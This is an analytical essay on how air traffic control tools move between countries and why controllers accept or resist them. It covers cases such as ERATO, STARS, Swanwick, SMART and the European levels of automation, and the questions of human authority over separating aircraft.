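Controllers in Paris and Bordeaux laid out their paper strips differently, even though they worked for the same provider. The differences are bigger when a tool comes from another country. Its new users may handle different kinds of traffic, have different agreements with neighbouring centres and divide the work within a sector team differently. Providers still buy from abroad because control software takes years to develop and a product that already works elsewhere seems safer to buy.

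Working methods clash at borders even without a new tool. Stuchlik says a neighbouring country can require aircraft to enter its airspace at a particular altitude, and the French controller then struggles to get them there in time. Spanish controllers, backed by their unions, complained that the French did not work as well as they would have liked. A conflict detection tool from abroad can't make correct predictions unless it accounts for local agreements such as these altitude requirements.

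### ERATO and the Brindisi centre

ERATO, the French system that filters the traffic on the display, is hard to export because its software contains a model of how French controllers normally work. In March 2014 the heads of the French and Italian providers, DSNA and ENAV, signed an agreement to develop it further and put it into service in both countries. ENAV (2014) announced that 700 controllers would be using it in 2015, starting at Brest, Bordeaux and Brindisi, in south-east Italy.

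On the day of signing, ENAV's chief executive, Massimo Garbini, called the reaction of Italian controllers in real-time simulations "very positive". A chief executive is likely to be favourable at that point, and the announcement doesn't include the number of participants, any measurements or any criticisms, so it can't show whether the controllers had reservations.

A year later, in a joint statement in March 2015, DGAC's navigation service and ENAV repeated their promise, with the same 700 controllers and the same date. They also said that in the second quarter of that year they would invite bids to develop the ERATO server. That left six to nine months to choose a supplier, finish the software, test it and train the controllers.

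Brest completed its change to ERATO in December 2015, when Brindisi seems to have only started. PON Infrastrutture e Reti's *Deconflicting tool*, an entry in the records of an Italian public investment programme, lists a project at the Brindisi centre that ran from December 2015 to July 2018. The programme contributed €4.6 million. The entry does not use the name ERATO, but the buyer, the centre and the purpose match the agreement. If this was the ERATO project, it ended more than two and a half years after the date the providers had announced.

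It is doubtful whether Brindisi's controllers ever used ERATO with live traffic. The funding entry covers only money and dates. In January 2022 DGAC was still publishing its old promise that they would use it at the end of 2015. Italy had adopted ERATO on paper, but neither provider appears to have announced that it went into service there.

ENAV did install a different aid, which automatically alerts en-route controllers to potential conflicts within a warning time that the provider can adjust, according to SESAR Deployment Manager's *ENAV completes SESAR deployment Implementation Project Automatic Tactical Controller Tool implementation*. The original ERATO was deliberately designed not to give controllers that information.

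Some of ERATO's functions may have reached Italy as part of 4-Flight, the larger control system into which the two providers planned to incorporate them. The Italian 4-Flight project also took longer than planned. SESAR Deployment Manager's *4-Flight deployment in Italy 2019-2020* lists it as completed in December 2023, three years after the period in its title. PON Infrastrutture e Reti's *Sesar 4 Flight Brindisi* shows that the investment programme put €34 million into the Brindisi part. Most of that money would have been needed even without ERATO, so the figure does not measure the cost of importing the tool.

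There is no evidence in this record that Italian controllers rejected a French way of working. The delay appears to have been an ordinary procurement and software delay. As well as being a customer, ENAV co-developed Coflight, the flight-data system that ERATO worked with.

Any foreign buyer would face a difficulty with the design, because the filter relies on where flights normally start to descend. In the earlier example with seven aircraft, it hid aircraft F, at flight level 390, because flights on its route normally start to descend 30 miles after the crossing point. Suppose that at another centre they normally start 14 miles before it. Descending at 2,000 feet a minute, F would reach level 350 just as it met aircraft B head-on.

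A filter that still followed the French rule would leave F off the display. ERATO's alarm for abnormal behaviour should go off when F began its descent, about two minutes before the aircraft met, but it would also go off for every other flight on that route. To adapt ERATO properly, the buyer would therefore have to study what its own controllers expect and rewrite the rules to match. This would repeat part of the research the French centre CENA had done, and the buyer would have to pay for it before seeing any benefit.

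### American controllers and STARS

The FAA bought STARS, a display system for its approach controllers, from the American company Raytheon in the 1990s. Raytheon had based it on AutoTrac, a commercial product that it had sold to air traffic authorities abroad, so American controllers were getting a system first developed for other users.

The FAA wanted something quick and cheap after the failure of the Advanced Automation System, the programme that was supposed to supply the computers for AERA. It signed the contract in September 1996 and expected to equip 172 facilities by 2005 for $940 million. Since the product already existed, the agency planned only limited testing of how well its controllers could work with it.

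Controllers tried STARS in 1997 and objected to it. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later described the main complaint. On the old equipment, controllers could adjust many features with knobs while watching the traffic. With STARS, they had to work through menus with a trackball and several keystrokes, which took their eyes off the aircraft. The technicians who would maintain the system objected that its alarms and colour codes did not match those of the backup system, so the same fault could look different on each.

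French controllers had said much the same about replacing a pencil with a mouse. In both cases the engineers had kept the function but changed the movement needed to perform it. A change of brightness is trivial information, but an approach controller may have a dozen aircraft turning and descending at the time.

The FAA dropped its plan to buy the product largely unchanged and worked with the controllers' union to redesign it. By 1999 the agency expected to spend $1.4 billion on 188 facilities and to finish in 2008. The average cost per facility had risen from about $5.5 million to $7.4 million. El Paso and Syracuse received an early version around the end of 1999, and Philadelphia began using the full system in November 2002. In 2004 the FAA approved the system for only about 50 facilities, at a total cost of roughly $1.46 billion, or $29 million each.

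These averages overstate the cost of the controllers' objections. They include development work that the FAA would have needed anyway, and the last figure spreads the cost of that work over far fewer sites. The FAA also kept adding requirements of its own. Still, a few controllers with a mock-up could have found the problem with the knobs in an afternoon, and discovering it after signing the contract was expensive.

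Controllers' objections to STARS were too specific to reflect a general dislike of computers or foreign habits, and controllers used the system after the designers changed the controls. Of these cases, STARS best supports the view that controllers reject tools because nobody consulted them early enough.

### American software at Swanwick

The control system at Britain's Swanwick centre is a clearer case of an import. IBM's American federal systems division won the contract and started from software it was writing for the FAA's Advanced Automation System. The division was later taken over by Loral and then by Lockheed Martin. In 1994 the FAA cut back and restructured the American programme, which left Britain adapting software that the FAA no longer wanted in that form.

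NATS had planned to open the centre in 1996 but did not move the traffic there until January 2002. The project cost about £623 million. Most of the delay came from getting a very large software system to work reliably, long before controllers depended on it for live traffic.

After the opening, some controllers complained that parts of the text on the new screens were hard to read. This was a serious fault in the display's design, because two airport codes or flight levels can differ by a single character, but it had nothing to do with American methods of separating aircraft. British controllers kept their paper strips in the move, so the new system disrupted their work less than it might have.

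The American software's main difficulties cannot have come from a poor fit with British conditions, because the programme that produced it had also failed in America, where the traffic, sectors and team roles were the ones it was designed for. The Swanwick case supports the engineering explanation, with finance as a lesser factor. Stuchlik notes that Britain needed heavy investment to modernise an ageing system at a time when the government was trying to keep public debt down.

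### AutoTrac in Hong Kong

In 2011 Hong Kong's Civil Aviation Department ordered a new version of AutoTrac, a Raytheon product in the same family as STARS, to replace its control system. The department had hoped to have the new system running by the end of 2012, but did not complete the change until November 2016.

The public argument that followed was about reliability. Reports described aircraft disappearing from displays for some seconds and false targets appearing. The department called these teething problems and set up an expert panel to advise on them. Legislators questioned whether the system was safe.

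Hong Kong's controllers had used an earlier version of AutoTrac since the late 1990s, so a foreign design was not new to them. Controllers anywhere would also find a display that drops an aircraft unacceptable. The case adds to the evidence of poor engineering but is little help in understanding how national methods differ.

### When controllers reject their own solutions

In all these cases the method, the software and the management changed together. To test whether people reject a machine because it solves problems differently, a researcher has to keep the quality of the solutions constant and vary only whose solutions they are. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes a way to do this.

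Strategic conformance is how closely a machine's solution matches the way the individual controller would have solved the problem. The idea came from MUFASA, a European research project on future levels of automation. Its researchers suspected that controllers distrusted automated advice partly because the machine reached its solutions differently than they would and did not show how.

In the first part of the experiment, each controller worked in a simulator where the same conflict came up four times, without knowing that it was a repeat. The researchers recorded the controllers' solutions. In the second part, the controller met the conflict again and received a suggestion that seemed to be computed by the machine but was in fact one of the recorded solutions. It was either the controller's own earlier solution, which Westin calls conformal, or a contrasting but safe solution from a colleague.

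Aircraft A and B, the crossing pair from the first section, illustrate the difference. One controller turns B 5 degrees left, so that it passes behind A at a distance of about 7.9 miles. A colleague turns B 10 degrees right, so that it passes in front of A at about 7.3 miles. Both turns keep the aircraft more than 5 miles apart, but the first controller might still dislike being told to turn B right.

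Sixteen experienced controllers took part in the main study. The researchers varied the source of the solution, the difficulty of the traffic and the authority of the machine. In some runs the machine acted only with the controller's consent (roughly level 5 on Sheridan's scale), and in others it acted unless the controller objected (roughly level 6). Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster.

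But in 25 per cent of cases they disagreed with advice that replayed their own solution.

That figure is a useful warning for anyone judging an imported tool. Suppose controllers disagreed with 40 per cent of the suggestions from a foreign system. It would be tempting to blame all of this on foreign methods. Yet if the same controllers would disagree with 25 per cent of their own solutions when a machine presented them, at most 15 points would be left for the mismatch to explain. (The 40 per cent is invented, and the 25 per cent comes from one experiment, so the subtraction shows only how large the correction might be.)

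#### Why they disagreed with themselves

One possible reason is that people discount advice because it comes from a machine. Westin tested this with five experienced controllers, who were told that some suggestions came from a person and others from an automated system. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human adviser, but they did not treat the two differently in the simulator. With five people, the test was likely to detect only a very large difference, so the question is still open.

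Inconsistency is a more promising explanation. A further analysis compared each controller's manual solutions to repeated conflicts. Individuals were consistent about the broad strategy, such as whether one aircraft passed in front of or behind the other, but not about the details, including whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees.

In the running example, a controller who wants A to go first can turn B 5 degrees left, or get the same distance by turning A 5 degrees left. The controller might choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. On Tuesday, the controller could well reject a replay of Monday's solution because it would match their strategy but not what they had in mind at that moment.

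The display also affected how trainees resolved conflicts. Nine trainees used two versions of a diagram that showed which options would avoid a conflict. One marked only bands of headings, and the other gave more information about how the conflicting aircraft were related. The trainees understood the second version better, and with it they more often changed an aircraft's speed, or its speed and heading together. Their solutions had been recorded with the first version, so advice that matched a trainee's own solutions with that version may not have matched them with the second.

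#### From individuals to countries

None of these experiments compared controllers from different countries, so applying their results to imported tools is an extrapolation. The most relevant result comes from the analysis of repeated conflicts, where controllers were fairly consistent with themselves but disagreed with one another. If the same is true within a single control room, a tool that followed "the French method" would not match how many French controllers work. A domestic tool would then have the same problem as a foreign one, though perhaps to a lesser degree.

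The one exception was that most controllers settled on the same geometry when a conflict favoured a certain kind of solution. A centre where the same awkward crossing occurs every day might well develop a shared habit, and a tool from a centre with different crossings would go against it. The habit would come from the airspace and would change if someone redesigned the routes.

The trainees' results also suggest that a mismatch can be temporary. People who work with a new display may begin to solve conflicts in the way the display makes easy to see. Bressolle similarly observed that controllers developed new methods with ERATO. A trial in the first week could therefore underestimate how well an imported tool will eventually suit its users, but it could also miss problems that appear only with long use.

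Westin's simulations differed from present-day control in ways that limit the comparison. They had more traffic, and controllers sent instructions by data link and could not change an aircraft's level. In the running example, they could not have sent B up to level 360, which might have been everyone's first choice.

Westin also warns that matching the advice to the person, or conformance, can increase trust regardless of how reliable the machine is. If a manufacturer copied local habits well enough, controllers might accept a poor tool whose faults they were supposed to find. Westin thinks conformance may be most useful when a tool is first introduced, which is also when users know least about its weaknesses.

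A display that shows the limits of a situation and leaves the solution open avoids some of this, because each controller can use it in their own way. It should therefore be easier to introduce in another country than a tool that recommends a turn. But leaving the solution open is not enough to prevent objections. STARS did not recommend solutions to conflicts, and controllers still objected to how they had to operate it.

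### Airspace, engineering and a say in the design

These cases give surprisingly little direct evidence that differences in airspace and team roles caused the trouble with imported systems, though that is the most natural explanation. ERATO's rules would need local knowledge, and Mackay's comparison of Paris with Maastricht shows how much a tool's value can depend on the traffic. But no documented objection from Brindisi, Swanwick or Hong Kong was based on how work was divided within the sector team. Perhaps buyers deal with such differences before controllers see the product, and the cost is not listed separately in the general adaptation budget. Buyers may also avoid tools that obviously would not fit.

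Poor engineering explains more of the lost time. It accounts for most of the delay at Swanwick and for the complaints in Hong Kong, and probably for a good part of what happened at Brindisi. Importing a system can make engineering harder because the people who wrote the original code are far away, may work for a company that has since been sold, and have other customers to satisfy. But the technical failures at Brest, where a French centre used a French tool, show that domestic systems have the same kind of trouble.

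The explanation that controllers resisted because they were excluded from design fits STARS best, and it fits the complaint about legibility at Swanwick to some extent. Buying an existing product makes exclusion more likely because the main design decisions are made before local controllers hear of it. The buyer saves money only if it keeps most of those decisions, and each change its controllers ask for brings the cost closer to that of a new system, as the FAA found.

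That gives managers a reason not to ask controllers, but it is a poor one because the controllers will find the faults anyway, and changes cost more after the contract is signed.

### Labour relations in four countries

Stuchlik compared how France, Germany, Britain and Spain organised air traffic control at the end of the 1990s. The comparison is relevant to whether controllers and engineers could discuss tools with each other, though it does not cover imported tools.

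| Country | Organisation in 2000 | Stuchlik's account |
|---|---|---|
| France | State administration with a partly separate budget | Sharp divisions; frank discussion risked open conflict |
| Germany | Company owned by the federal government, with controllers represented on its board | More contractual relations and less conflict than before the reform |
| Spain | Agency with its own management and budget | The same improvement as in Germany |
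| Britain | State-owned company, with a partial sale planned | Reform made it easier to invest in an outdated system |

In Germany, controllers could also move into other jobs in the organisation. Stuchlik thought this spread respect as well as skills. Controllers who left the control room used to lose standing and no longer counted among the "lords", as maintenance technicians called controllers. Such moves would also help when a provider buys a foreign system, because an engineer who used to be a controller might notice a badly placed menu before the provider signs the contract.

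French unions disputed the contrast. Georges Halleux, of the union SPAC/CFDT, pointed out at the same seminar that many French engineers had risen through internal promotion since 1970 and that controllers had held engineer grade since 1991. Some had reached management. The unions opposed turning the French service into an agency, partly because they believed the service had shown it could improve without that change.

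There was also little evidence that reform improved performance. It concerned punctuality, and Stuchlik said only that reform had probably helped. Halleux replied that by March 2000 Germany, Britain and Spain were causing as many delays as France. Sophie Le Querler, of the controllers' union SNCTA, added that the Germans tended to let aircraft take off on time and then make them wait in the air, in which case a count of late departures would understate German delays.

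Labour relations can explain what happened to controllers' objections to a particular menu or filter, but not why it was unsuitable. French controllers could refuse equipment because they could stop traffic by striking. American federal controllers have no legal right to strike, and the government dismissed those who did in 1981. Their union still got STARS redesigned, because it had a concrete safety complaint and Congress was willing to listen.

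Bad relations probably do their damage earlier, by keeping controllers out of discussions. Michel Berry, who chaired the seminar, reported that many people in French aviation could not imagine admitting controllers to a body that would discuss the future of the system, because they thought it would be unmanageable. Berry considered excluding them a losing strategy, since controllers everywhere have considerable power.

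## What countries use in 2026

By December 2026, en-route centres in Europe, Asia and the United States were dividing work between software and controllers in much the same way, regardless of who built their systems. The software predicts conflicts, and a controller decides how to respond and instructs the pilot. Systems designed to automate more of this work were still prototypes or ran only in simulators. The United States also introduced an AI tool that autumn, but it plans traffic flows and does not separate aircraft.

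The evidence behind the table is uneven. Press reports and official documents cover the American planning tool into late November 2026. Most of the other entries rest on older descriptions, many by the providers themselves, and the evidence is weakest for the Asian entries. In the table, "Both" means that software shows predicted conflicts and controllers also look for them.

| Country or centre | Tool | Who detects conflicts | Who chooses the solution | Who issues the instruction | Date and status |
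|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, en-route centres | ERAM, with a conflict probe | Both | Controller | Controller | In service at the 20 continental centres since 2015 |
| United States, traffic planning | SMART | Not its job; it predicts congestion | Local managers accept or reject reroutes | No instructions for separation | Washington area from 21 September 2026, nationwide from 10 November |
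| France: Reims, Aix, Paris | 4-Flight | Both | Controller | Controller | In service since 2022 (Reims, Aix) and 2024 (Paris) |
| France: Brest, Bordeaux | ERATO and the separation tool SEP | Both | Controller | Controller | Brest changed over in 2015–16, Bordeaux later; 4-Flight planned |
| Italy | Tactical controller tool | Both | Controller | Controller | Installed; 4-Flight project completed in December 2023 |
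| Britain, Swanwick | iFACTS | Both | Controller | Controller | In service since 2011 |
| Britain, research | Project Bluebird's agents | Agent | Agent | Agent | Simulator; live trials planned for 2026 |
| Maastricht | Decision tool; ARGOS | Both | Controller, with the tool's help | Controller | Decision tool in service since March 2024; ARGOS a prototype |
| Japan | TEPS | Both | Controller | Controller | In service |
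| Singapore | LORADS III | Both | Controller | Controller | In service since 2013 |
| India: Delhi, Mumbai | Commercial control systems | Poorly documented | Controller | Controller | In service; controllers asked for upgrades in 2025 |

The American conflict probe descends from the one part of AERA that reached the control room. It compares flight plans about 20 minutes ahead, mainly for the radar associate. The associate has to think of a new route or level, and can then try it out to see whether the software predicts a conflict.

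### What the new American tool does

The FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) for flights at the three main airports around Washington, and seven weeks later extended it to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres. Its developer, Air Space Intelligence, had won a 12-year, $875 million contract in June. According to the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026), the contract also covers a new system for the agency's national command centre, which balances demand for airspace against capacity. SMART is an enhancement of that system.

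The FAA's SMART tool combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. Airlines and the FAA often plan from different data, so they may not discover a problem until an aircraft is at the gate or already flying. SMART gives them the same information before departure.

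The FAA's SMART AI system can help planners manage traffic around storms. The FAA normally closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around bad weather, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely fly through (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*). SMART predicts how the weather will affect traffic over time, so planners can keep more of those gaps open. Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, said the older system would often have ruled out flights that could go (Hurt, 2026, *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*).

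FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which forwards them to the facilities responsible for the airspace. Local managers there decide whether to act (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). If they accept a reroute, it goes to the airline, which can still refuse it. This is about level 4 on Sheridan's ten-level scale, a suggestion that people must approve and carry out, although the decision concerns a flow of traffic.

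### Does SMART separate aircraft?

According to the FAA's fact sheet, SMART will identify "potential conflicts before they occur". "Conflicts" has a looser meaning here than in conflict detection tools, and covers clashes between schedules and routes, such as too many flights planning to use the same airspace in the same hour. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that controllers keep responsibility for separation.

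A plan made before take-off could hardly separate individual aircraft anyway. Aircraft A and B, the crossing pair from the first section, will pass 2.8 miles apart because B is 4 miles further from the crossing point. At 480 knots, a one-minute delay puts an aircraft 8 miles further back. If B leaves one minute late, the two pass about 8.5 miles apart and there is no conflict. If B leaves 30 seconds early, they reach the crossing point together. A planner can usefully predict that the sector will be crowded at that hour, but not which two aircraft will come too close.

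Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has described SMART in similar terms. In a speech on 15 September, he promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI and said it would give controllers information and would not be "the most complicated AI" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). A month later, he called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said that controllers would always control the airspace (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). His department added that the system did not actively manage aircraft in flight.

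Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, likewise said the AI does the computation and the human operator decides whether to take its advice: "they are the decider, they are the judge". But he was referring to traffic managers who look after all of American airspace, not the executive controllers who talk to pilots.

The stated philosophy matches the tool's authority over separation, but it doesn't settle who can refuse a reroute. Hurt writes that local controllers can choose whether to accept one, while Pope and Ryan write that local managers make that choice. Lawmakers asked the FAA whether a controller could override a recommendation after the facility's leadership had accepted it. The answer matters because the controller has to separate whatever traffic the plan produces.

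Suppose a sector has 12 aircraft in it and planners send three more through a gap between two storms. The number of aircraft rises by 25 per cent, but the number of pairs of aircraft rises by 59 per cent, from 66 to 105, and the storms leave less room to turn aircraft. SMART's data on capacity and staffing should help planners avoid this. But planners could also use the data to fill every sector closer to its limit, which would increase controllers' work even though SMART doesn't direct any aircraft.

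### The first results

The FAA counted 180 rerouted flights in the 50 days to 10 November, or three to four a day. They saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each, for a total of 30 hours and roughly 14,000 gallons. Guy told Hurt in an interview that more than 200 flights had been rerouted nationwide.

The 180 flights probably include some from the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions, although Pope places them in the Washington area. Hurt reports that the FAA had already extended SMART to those three regions in October, and one flight that the FAA gave as an example, which saved 42 minutes, was going from Tampa to Dallas and had no reason to go near Washington.

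According to Delta Air Lines, which supports the programme, 29 of its Atlanta flights accepted reroutes around weather on 4 November, and FAA facilities in the area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations (86 per cent) that day.

The high acceptance rate may mean that the recommendations were good, or that busy managers approved them without much scrutiny. To find out, the FAA would have to check whether the accepted reroutes led flights into bad weather or crowded sectors, and what would have happened with the eight that the facilities rejected. It would also have to compare the recommendations with the choices of experienced planners working without SMART, because some of the 180 reroutes might have been obvious to them. The published figures cover time and fuel, but not controllers' workload or safety.

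### The controllers' union and Congress

The controllers' union, NATCA, had set out its terms before the launch. "Humans will separate airplanes," its president, Nick Daniels, said in April 2026, as quoted in *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. He also said that the country had lacked a system to help manage the airspace before the day begins, which is SMART's purpose. The union was therefore open to a planning tool, provided that people kept the job of separating aircraft. Daniels spoke five months before anyone used SMART with real traffic, so his comments can't show what controllers think of the tool in practice. In November, Hurt found some aviation unions still wary and worried that modernisation would reduce human jobs.

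Democrats in Congress have criticized the tool more sharply. In October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend it because they had seen no safety evaluation and knew of no training for the staff who would use it. House Democrats also asked the Government Accountability Office for an audit. They wrote that front-line safety workers apparently had little or no say in SMART's development and had received limited training. If so, the FAA repeated its mistake with STARS, the display system that controllers first saw after the agency had signed the contract. The lawmakers are political opponents of the administration, and their letter is not independent evidence of what happened inside the FAA.

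The FAA had planned to evaluate the tool for 90 days, until 20 December. It extended the tool to the whole country on day 50.

Three days after that, a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop. The FAA and Air Space Intelligence both said SMART was not involved, and the agency pointed out that the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) describes a further letter, sent by 24 House Democrats on 24 November. They said they had still received no substantive evidence that the FAA had properly validated the system, asked what would happen if it went down, and raised reports of retaliation against employees who had questioned its rapid introduction. They requested a reply by 30 November.

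None of this shows that SMART is unsafe. A bad reroute can waste fuel or crowd a sector, but several people have a chance to stop it before a controller has to deal with the result. The reason for more testing is to learn how those people behave when the advice is usually right, and 50 days of successful reroutes provide little evidence about that.

### Europe's two scales

American officials have promised that controllers will stay in charge, while European institutions have set out the steps by which a machine might take over. The current European ATM Master Plan, the EU's shared plan for modernising air traffic management, dates from December 2024 and extends to 2045. It defines six levels of automation for any kind of technology. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has three classes for systems that use AI, each divided in two. The steps of the two scales correspond closely.

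| Master Plan level | Closest EASA class | What the machine does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: low automation | 1A: assistance (augmentation) | Gathers and prepares information | Makes every decision |
| 1: decision support | 1B: assistance (support for decisions) | Offers options | Chooses and acts |
| 2: resolution support | 2A: human-AI teaming (cooperation) | Proposes the best solution and carries it out once approved | Approves it or substitutes another |
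| 3: conditional automation | 2B: human-AI teaming (collaboration) | Chooses a solution and carries it out | Supervises, and overrides poor decisions |
| 4: confined automation | 3A: advanced automation (safeguarded) | Does everything within a set scope and calls for help outside it | Responds to the call |
| 5: full automation | 3B: advanced automation (unsupervised) | Does everything | Has no part in the operation |

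EASA's two kinds of teaming, cooperation and collaboration, differ in how much authority the person keeps as well as in how much work the machine does. In cooperation, the system helps the person reach the person's own goal in a way agreed beforehand, and the person keeps full authority. In collaboration, both work on a shared problem and either may take the initiative, so they need a common picture of the traffic and a way to discuss it. The person then has only partial authority. A system that turned aircraft B by itself while the controller watched would count as collaboration, even if the controller could cancel the turn.

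At level 4 the controller no longer watches the traffic continuously, so safety depends on the machine detecting that it has reached its limits and on how early it alerts the controller. In the earlier takeover example, the controller had to start speaking at least 82 seconds before A and B's closest approach. If the machine alerted the controller two minutes before the closest approach, the controller would have 38 seconds to find the pair, understand the problem and choose a solution.

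The tools European controllers use for separation are at level 0 of this scale, or level 1 where they present options. Maastricht wants ARGOS to handle quiet night traffic, which would be level 3 or 4, depending on whether a controller had to supervise. The levels are plans, and a machine has no authority until a regulator approves that particular system. IFATCA complains that such scales make removing the controller the goal. That is a fair reading of level 5, but EASA's first detailed proposal for AI rules, in November 2025, dealt with assistance and teaming and left advanced automation for later.

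### France's 4-Flight

4-Flight gives French controllers electronic displays and a flight-data system that updates each predicted trajectory with the instructions they enter. It warns them of conflicts, but they still choose the solution and give it to the pilot.

The French provider, DSNA, ordered the system from the manufacturer Thales in 2011 and expected to have it in service around 2015. In 2018 the finance committee of the French Senate criticised the delays and cost of the country's modernisation. Reims became the first centre to use the system in April 2022, and Aix followed that December. DSNA had to restrict traffic at each centre while controllers got used to the new equipment.

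Athis-Mons, where Mackay had studied paper strips, changed over in early 2024, about a quarter of a century after that fieldwork.

French unions have bargained hard over the modernisation, but mostly about the terms of work. In April 2024 the largest controllers' union, SNCTA, called off a strike after agreeing with the authorities on pay and other measures to accompany a reform that would change controllers' working patterns. A smaller union, UNSA-ICNA, went on strike in July 2025 over staff shortages, a planned clocking-in system and equipment it considered obsolete. The union wanted newer equipment, so it was not resisting computers. These disputes can delay a system or raise its price, as the bonus for using a keyboard did in 1965, but they have not settled how much authority the software gets.

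### Britain's iFACTS

Controllers at Swanwick kept their paper strips when the centre opened in 2002 and replaced them with iFACTS in 2011. The system predicts trajectories up to 18 minutes ahead and compares them automatically. One display plots each pair of aircraft that may come close, with the time left on one axis and the predicted distance between them on the other. Aircraft A and B would appear at about 10 minutes and 2.8 miles.

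Another display shows which levels are free for a selected aircraft. In the earlier picture of seven aircraft, a controller who selected B would see that D blocked level 340 and that 360 was clear. The software also warns when an aircraft departs from its clearance. All this requires controllers to enter every instruction electronically, a chore that French controllers had refused when it didn't benefit them.

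iFACTS displays the predicted conflict that the original ERATO deliberately withheld, though neither tool chooses the turn. Controllers at Brest now see the distance as well, on SEP, so the most distinctive French idea, withholding the answer to preserve skills, has largely disappeared from the country's control rooms.

A failure in Britain also showed how much traffic depends on software that makes no decisions about separation. On 28 August 2023, the system that processes incoming flight plans received one it could not interpret, and both the system and its backup shut down. Staff entered plans by hand, far more slowly, and NATS restricted traffic for hours. Controllers could still separate the aircraft that were flying. American lawmakers who ask about an outage of SMART are worried about a similar failure, though SMART should be easier to do without because its advice is optional.

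### Japan, Singapore and India

The controller's formal role in these countries is clear, but public descriptions include little about how often controllers rely on the aids or what happens when they ignore a warning.

One aim of CARATS, Japan's long-term plan for air traffic, is to make the best use of both human and machine abilities. Japan's en-route system, TEPS, calculates trajectories and helps controllers find conflicts, so it has about the same authority as the British and French tools. Japanese researchers have also studied controllers' thinking, as CENA did in France. In 2012 Satoru Inoue, Kazuo Furuta and colleagues published a model of how en-route controllers reason, based on observation of their work. This is more a research tradition than an operating policy, and TEPS doesn't necessarily contain such a model.

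In Singapore, the system in service alerts controllers to predicted conflicts. In a more ambitious laboratory project, researchers at Nanyang Technological University have trained software on controllers' own solutions to simulated conflicts, so that its suggestions match the way each controller works. This puts strategic conformance into practice. Westin found that controllers disagreed with a quarter of the suggestions that replayed their own solutions, a problem this software would also have to overcome.

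In 2025, India's air traffic controllers' guild complained to members of parliament that the systems at Delhi and Mumbai were slow and out of date, and compared them unfavourably with those in Europe and the United States. The guild was demanding better automation, as the French union was when it complained about obsolete equipment.

Markus Klopf, an executive at the control-room supplier Frequentis, expects automation to advance more slowly in places with plenty of staff, according to CANSO's *Searching for human-machine teaming best practices*. This is plausible, but a shortage of staff has not been enough to shift the job of separating aircraft from controllers to machines. In the United States, the controllers' union has warned of too few controllers for more than a decade, yet the country's main new AI tool plans traffic flows and does not separate aircraft.

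### How much practice has converged

National approaches really have converged on detection and decision, as shown by what happens if nobody responds to the software. With every separation tool in the table that is in service, A and B keep flying towards each other until a controller speaks to one of them. If no manager accepts a SMART recommendation, the flight keeps its original route. By contrast, ERASMUS and the strongest mode of CODA would have acted even if the controller did nothing.

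Stated philosophy is a much poorer guide. Klopf says that designers of air traffic automation make sure the controller "always remains in the loop", but that could describe anything from a coloured warning to a turn instruction that the machine will send in ten seconds. Klopf also thinks full automation is technically possible and expects the division of work between controller and machine to change as attitudes do. The Maastricht centre and the American government describe quite different futures, but in December 2026 controllers at Maastricht and in the United States still had to choose the heading.

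The tools still differ in how far they go before that point. The American probe mainly serves the second member of the sector team, while iFACTS shows predictions to the controller who talks to pilots. ERATO still filters the traffic in a way the others do not. Maastricht has gone furthest towards helping controllers choose a solution. Plans differ more than tools do, since American officials have publicly ruled out unsupervised operation and Europe has a written path to it.

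Because these centres have all adopted machine detection, they also share a weakness: the predictions are only as accurate as the instructions that controllers enter. Klopf points out that in extreme weather controllers may be too busy to enter them in time, which produces false alarms and could hide a real conflict. If a controller turns B around a storm and has no time to enter the change, the software will keep warning of a conflict between A and B based on B's old track, and may miss the aircraft that B is now approaching.
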